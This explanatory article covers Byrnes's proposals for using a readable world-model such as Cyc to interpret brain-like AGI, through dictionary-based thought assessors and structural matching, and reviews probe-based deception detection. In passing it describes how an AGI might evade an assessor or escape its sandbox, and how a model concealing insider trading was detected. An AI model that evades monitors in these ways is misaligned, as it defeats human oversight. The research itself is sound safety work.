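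Outside researchers could try this only with Cycorp's help. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), a response to Lenat and Marcus, calls Cyc's reception outside the company lukewarm and suggests this may be partly because Cyc is a closed system.

Lenat died in August 2023, a month after he and Marcus finished their paper. In December 2024 Cycorp was still offering Cyc to businesses for uses such as hospital operations and supply chains, and in July 2026 its website still presented Cyc as a product. As of December 2026, there is no public sign that anyone has bought the company or that it has released the full knowledge base.

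## Where does the idea fit in Byrnes's plans for brain-like AGI?

Byrnes returned to the idea in 2022, while he was publishing *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of fifteen posts. The series is about brain-like AGI, his term for a future AGI that learns and makes decisions by principles similar to those of the human brain. Nobody has built one, and Byrnes thinks large language models are a very different kind of algorithm.

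In the series, he described three uses for a human-legible world-model. Programmers could load it into a new AGI as a starting point, use its concept names to monitor the AGI's thoughts, or compare it with the world-model the AGI had built.

### What a brain-like AGI would be

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, the second post of the series, Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. More than 90% of it by volume, including the cortex, learns from scratch, meaning that it starts with learning rules and a wiring plan but no useful content, much like a neural network with random weights. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has innate circuits that work from birth and supply the brain's rewards, so that pain is bad and eating when hungry is good.

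Neuroscientists disagree about whether the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes expects support from some researchers who model the brain as a learning network, and opposition from evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, who think the cortex has innate modules. His worry about unlabelled world-models doesn't depend on who is right, because an AI that learns from scratch will have one even if the brain doesn't learn that way.

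The programmers of a brain-like AGI would write its reward function, the code that determines what counts as good or bad for it. Suppose they want the AGI to try to cure Alzheimer's disease. They can't write that into the code, because the AGI either hasn't learned the concept of Alzheimer's yet or has stored it somewhere in a huge unlabelled data structure. Byrnes points out that the same problem arose in evolution. Genes can't directly make people want descendants, because they can't specify which neurons will come to represent that idea.

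The brain partly gets around this with what Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, trained functions that each take the current thought and predict one thing about it. For example, a person who thinks about biting into a lemon starts to salivate because an assessor has learned which patterns of activity tend to come before a need for saliva. It learns this from what happens next, so the genes don't need to specify where "lemon" is represented. In an AGI, programmers could choose other things to predict, such as whether a plan involves being helpful or will lead to a better solar panel.

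Few AI researchers now look to the brain for guidance. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes how brain research inspired early deep learning, and how by around 2020 many in the field favoured simple, general-purpose methods instead. Byrnes nevertheless expects researchers to end up with something brain-like.

### From Cyc to any readable world-model

Byrnes was already less committed to Cyc in *A better open-source human-legible world-model*, his 2022 entry for the Future Fund. He still thought open-sourcing Cyc was promising, but he asked for a world-model from any source, with clearer labels, wider coverage, fewer errors and some measure of how certain each entry was. He admitted that he didn't know what was already available, but argued that because people were building knowledge graphs for other purposes, it would be "quite a coincidence" if the results were exactly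 right for interpretability.

Three months later Byrnes added a link to a fuller version from the last post of the series, where he had listed it as one of several open research programmes. The goal was now to make the biggest and best open-source human-legible world-model possible. An AGI's own world-model might grow to terabytes and include ideas that people would need years to understand, if they could understand them at all. Byrnes thought a large readable world-model would be a powerful tool for making sense of the AGI's, and that a bigger and better one would help more.

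Cyc became less important as he revised the series. In the 2024 text he suggested "cutting a giant check to open-source Cyc", or developing something similar another way. In January 2026 he changed this to say he had "mused about" open-sourcing Cyc, which was probably just one of many ways to get such a world-model. He now says that if machine learning can produce one better and more cheaply, people should use that, which was roughly Gwern's position in 2021.

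Byrnes added a note to *Let's buy out Cyc, for use in AGI interpretability systems* that month, referring readers to the research programme for his revised view. He didn't list which parts of the post were outdated, but the most obvious thing he dropped is the purchase.

### A head start for an infant AGI

In its infancy, an AGI that learns from scratch has no concept of honesty, so nobody can make it want to be honest, but it is already learning and trying things out. Byrnes expects it to act haphazardly at best, and at worst to make dangerous plans against people's interests. He describes a race between programmers trying to shape its motives and the AGI, which may escape the sealed computer system it is learning in.

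A ready-made world-model might shorten this period. If the AGI started with a labelled entry for "honesty", its programmers could attach a reward to it on the first day and would know where to find it later. Byrnes raised this possibility in a footnote and wrote "I dunno" about whether it could be done with something like Cyc.

One difficulty is that Cyc stores logical sentences, while a brain-like AGI would need adjustable connections of varying strength, with links to sight, sound and movement. Cyc's assertions about horses would not enable an AGI with a camera to recognise a horse. Cyc is also too small. If each of its 30 million rules became one connection, they would make up only 3% of the billion connections in Byrnes's example of an AGI's world-model. The AGI would have to learn the other 97% itself, without labels.

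The AGI would also revise the part it started with. For example, it might notice that people rarely challenge honest statements, and its "honesty" entry might gradually come to mean "statements that nobody challenges". The "honesty" label would then be misleading. Programmers could prevent this by freezing the entry, but then the AGI couldn't improve a poor first definition. The original labels might be most useful for helping people identify neighbouring entries that have no labels.

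### An assessor for every word

Byrnes's second use needs only a list of concepts. He suggested giving the AGI 30,000 extra Thought Assessors, one for each word in the dictionary. The first would detect whether the current thought "has something to do with AARDVARK". He calls this ersatz interpretability, because it shows people what an AGI is thinking about even if they don't understand its world-model.

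Byrnes doesn't give a formula for an assessor, but the simplest would be a weighted sum:

```
score = w1*x1 + w2*x2 + ... + wn*xn + b
```

The x's are numbers that describe the AGI's current thought, such as the activity of its artificial neurons. The w's (weights) and b are numbers the assessor learns from labelled examples. Byrnes imagined showing the AGI YouTube videos labelled throughout to indicate when each assessor should be active. If an aardvark appears and the "aardvark" score is low, training adjusts the weights to raise it. Afterwards, the programmers could freeze the assessors and put the AGI to work, though it might have to return to labelled videos occasionally as its world-model changed.

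Byrnes didn't know how much computation this would take, but thought a very large number of assessors might add only 1% to the total. That doesn't seem far-fetched, going by some invented but plausible numbers. If 10,000 numbers describe a thought, each assessor's weighted sum takes 10,000 multiplications, and 30,000 assessors, one per dictionary word, take 300 million. For an AGI that does 100 billion multiplications per thought, that adds 0.3%. Using 300,000 Cyc concepts instead would add 3%. More accurate assessors could take far more computation. Byrnes believes the brain uses orders of magnitude more neurons to judge whether a thought is good or bad than to decide whether to salivate, and that it makes the first judgment more accurately as a result.

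The labels could be the bigger expense. A hundred examples for each of 300,000 concepts would require 30 million labels, although one video can supply many of them and a language model could do much of the labelling. Cyc would contribute the list of concepts, which has separate entries for the two kinds of pen. Byrnes offered Cyc as only one way to improve on the dictionary and expected people who knew machine learning to think of better ones.

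The AGI itself would not use these scores. Byrnes would have other assessors, for safety and for the task, decide which plans it pursues. He would give each of their scores strongly diminishing returns, or set a minimum that a plan has to reach. If he just added the scores up, an excellent score from one safety assessor could make up for catastrophic scores from the rest.

Byrnes presumed that the dictionary scores would go only to the programmers, for testing and monitoring. There is good reason not to use them to score the AGI's plans as well, since an AGI that looks for high-scoring plans will sometimes find one that scores well through an assessor's error. If thoughts about poison lowered a plan's score, the AGI might settle on a way of thinking about poison that the "poison" assessor didn't detect, and the programmers would lose their warning.

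Researchers already do something similar with linear probes, which use the same weighted sum. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the language model Llama 3.3 70B, using simple examples of honesty and deception. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, such as the model concealing insider trading. The best probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses when its threshold was set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary chat responses. The researchers called this promising, but not good enough to be a robust defence.

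According to Astral Codex Ten, methods that map many neurons to many concepts have generally failed to beat simpler methods at practical jobs such as lie detection. This is encouraging for ersatz interpretability, which needs no such map.

But it would have to work on a much larger scale. At Byrnes's rate of about five thoughts a second, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean 180 false alarms an hour from one assessor and 5.4 million from 30,000 assessors. Programmers would need software to pick out the few alarms that mattered.

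The programmers would also have to work out how the concepts fit together. If the assessors for "patient", "drug" and "dose" all gave high scores, the AGI might be planning to cure someone or to poison them. Byrnes describes a related difficulty, which he calls the first-person problem. An assessor trained on videos of Alice deceiving Bob may detect any thought about deception, including the AGI's worry that somebody is deceiving it, but the programmers most want to know whether the AGI itself intends to deceive. They could label the AGI's own actions instead, but they would have to let it act first and could label only the lies they caught.

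Even so, assessors have one big advantage over reading the world-model directly. Byrnes compared judging an AGI's thoughts to trying to tell how Magnus Carlsen was doing in a chess game from a printout of the connections in his brain. One reader replied that Carlsen's own brainstem doesn't understand his chess either. It only needs predictions about things it can recognise, and programmers could likewise train assessors to predict things that people understand.

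### Matching two world-models by their structure

Byrnes worried that Thought Assessors would give "a rather small, foggy, and distorted window" into an AGI's world-model. He would like to prove that an AGI is motivated to be honest or not to hurt anyone, which requires knowing what the parts of its world-model mean.

One approach is to define concepts starting from the physical world. Byrnes associated this with John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher who studies "natural abstractions", and doubted that honesty or daytime could be described in terms of objects in three-dimensional space. Wentworth replied that his abstractions needn't have a location. For example, light readings taken all over a town rise and fall together, and "daytime" is the information they share.

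Byrnes's alternative was to start with a reference world-model, such as Cyc, that already has entries for honesty and daytime, and match it to the AGI's world-model. In 2021 he had wanted to use Cyc's facts to check links that researchers had already made, but in this version the pattern of connections would suggest the links. If an unlabelled node connects strongly to nodes that seem to mean "rain", "hand" and "fold", it may well mean "umbrella", which also makes the guess about "rain" a little more likely.

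Byrnes didn't expect the two to match neatly. At best, he hoped for the kind of fuzzy, many-to-many match he had described to the Future Fund, with some items on each side left unmatched. He saw no way to get from that to a rigorous proof, and had only "the faintest glimmer of hope".

That hope came from unsupervised machine translation, in which a program learns to translate without seeing any translated text. One version gives each English word a position in a many-dimensional space, so that words people use in similar ways are close together. It does the same for Spanish. Because speakers of both languages talk about much the same world, the two arrangements have similar shapes, and the program looks for a rotation that lines them up. Once "Monday" lies on top of "lunes", the program can match the two words as translations.

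Something similar works between AI models. An embedding model turns a passage of text into a long list of numbers, but two such models usually produce different numbers for the same passage. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a translator between pairs of these models, using outputs from each without labels showing which ones came from the same text. For the best pairs, the translated embeddings had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct ones, where 1 means the two lists point in exactly the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. The translator also matched more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings without a mistake.

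This is better evidence than Byrnes had in 2022 that structure alone can reveal which parts of two systems correspond. But the experiment was easier than his proposal in important ways. Jha and colleagues compared neural networks that had all learned from text, and gave them passages from the same collection, so topics came up about equally often in each network. Cyc is a set of logical statements that people chose to write down. An AGI that mostly designed computer chips would have a very different mix of thoughts from what is in Cyc, and a program that lined up the densest regions of each might match chip design with whatever topic Cyc covers most.

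Researchers could make the two sides more alike by turning Cyc's assertions into English and running them through an embedding model. They would then match the AGI with the embedding model's representation of Cyc, including its mistakes. The experiment also matched whole passages, whereas an overseer would need to identify individual concepts inside a plan. Byrnes knew of no work on matching a human-legible world-model with an AI's. He thought this might be because the idea was "stupid and doomed", or because nobody had a good enough open-source world-model to experiment on.

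### Three stars out of five

Byrnes rates each research programme at the end of the series by how enthusiastic he is about it:

| Research programme | Stars |
|---|---|
| Work out how the brain produces human social instincts | 5 |
| Decide what an AGI should do when its concepts break down in unfamiliar cases | 5 |
| Prove anything at all about what a learned world-model's contents mean | 5 |
| Combine the pieces into a complete plan | 5 |
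| Design better reward functions | 4 |
| Build the best open-source human-legible world-model | 3 |
| Build a secure, easy-to-use sandbox for AGIs | 3 |
| Check whether Byrnes is right about neuroscience | 3 |

The human-legible world-model shares the lowest rating. It could still contribute to a five-star programme, because a reference world-model is one of Byrnes's two suggested routes to a proof. He wasn't confident that any of the three uses was "both real and extremely impactful". Even if a superb human-legible world-model were available, he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that AGI programmers wouldn't use it, or that it would be only marginally better than a mediocre one.

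Byrnes was giving even odds on whether a better human-legible world-model would be more useful than a mediocre one, not on whether such world-models are useful at all. For instance, a rough list of concepts might be enough for Thought Assessors, in which case spending a fortune on a better list would achieve little.

Byrnes also sounded more cautious about interpretability in the January 2026 revision. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), he wrote that he had talked to a number of people who thought it was a silver bullet for brain-like AGI. He gave four reasons for doubt. Some of what an AGI learns may be impossible to put into words, like the thousands of small habits that make a salesperson charismatic. The other three are the problems in his example of 10 million unlabelled nodes: there are too many nodes, they change constantly, and developers face competition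 from companies that don't pause to read them.

Byrnes supports interpretability research and wants to use it as one part of a plan. People sometimes argue that a brain-like AGI would at least be easier to interpret than a language model, which he considers a red herring. He elsewhere compared this argument to preferring a 100 km asteroid strike to a 150 km one.

Of the uses for a human-legible world-model, Thought Assessors are the least affected by his warnings, because they run alongside the AGI without pausing it and don't require anyone to study the world-model entry by entry. They would still go out of date as the AGI learned, and no list of words would include the salesperson's unnamed habits. Structural matching would also spare people from labelling each entry by hand, but the program would have to repeat the match as the world-model changed, and people would have to check the result.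 A labelled starting point gives the least protection against continual learning, since the AGI begins to outgrow it immediately.

### Others who want a readable world-model

Byrnes noted that other researchers want human-legible world-models for their own reasons. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposed combining a mathematical model of how an AI affects the world with a precise statement of which effects are acceptable. A verifier would then have to prove that, according to the model, the AI stays within those limits.

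Dalrymple and colleagues' world-model would predict the results of an AI's actions, while Byrnes wanted one to help people read what the AI is thinking. The two projects could still share a lot of material. An AI can do harm through what people believe, promise and buy, so a model that covered only physics would miss much of the danger. Cyc includes a great deal about everyday social life. But a proof needs more than rules that are normally true, so Dalrymple and colleagues' model would also have to cover the exceptions or allow for them with probabilities.

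The 2025 *Research Agenda* on synthesising standalone world-models describes a more radical plan to produce a powerful world-model that people can read, with no agent on top of it to pursue goals. If that worked, researchers could read the learned world-model without Cyc as a translation aid. One reason for hope is that people can identify and reason about many of their own concepts, such as "cat" and "tree", although they can't explain most of the grammar they use. The agenda's author was cautiously optimistic about making such a world-model safe, but warned that the process of creating it might develop dangerous goals.

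Byrnes doubts that AI without goals of its own would be powerful enough. He thinks an AGI has to want things to come up with new ideas and inventions, and that a company that built only a passive tool would not stop another from building a dangerous agent.
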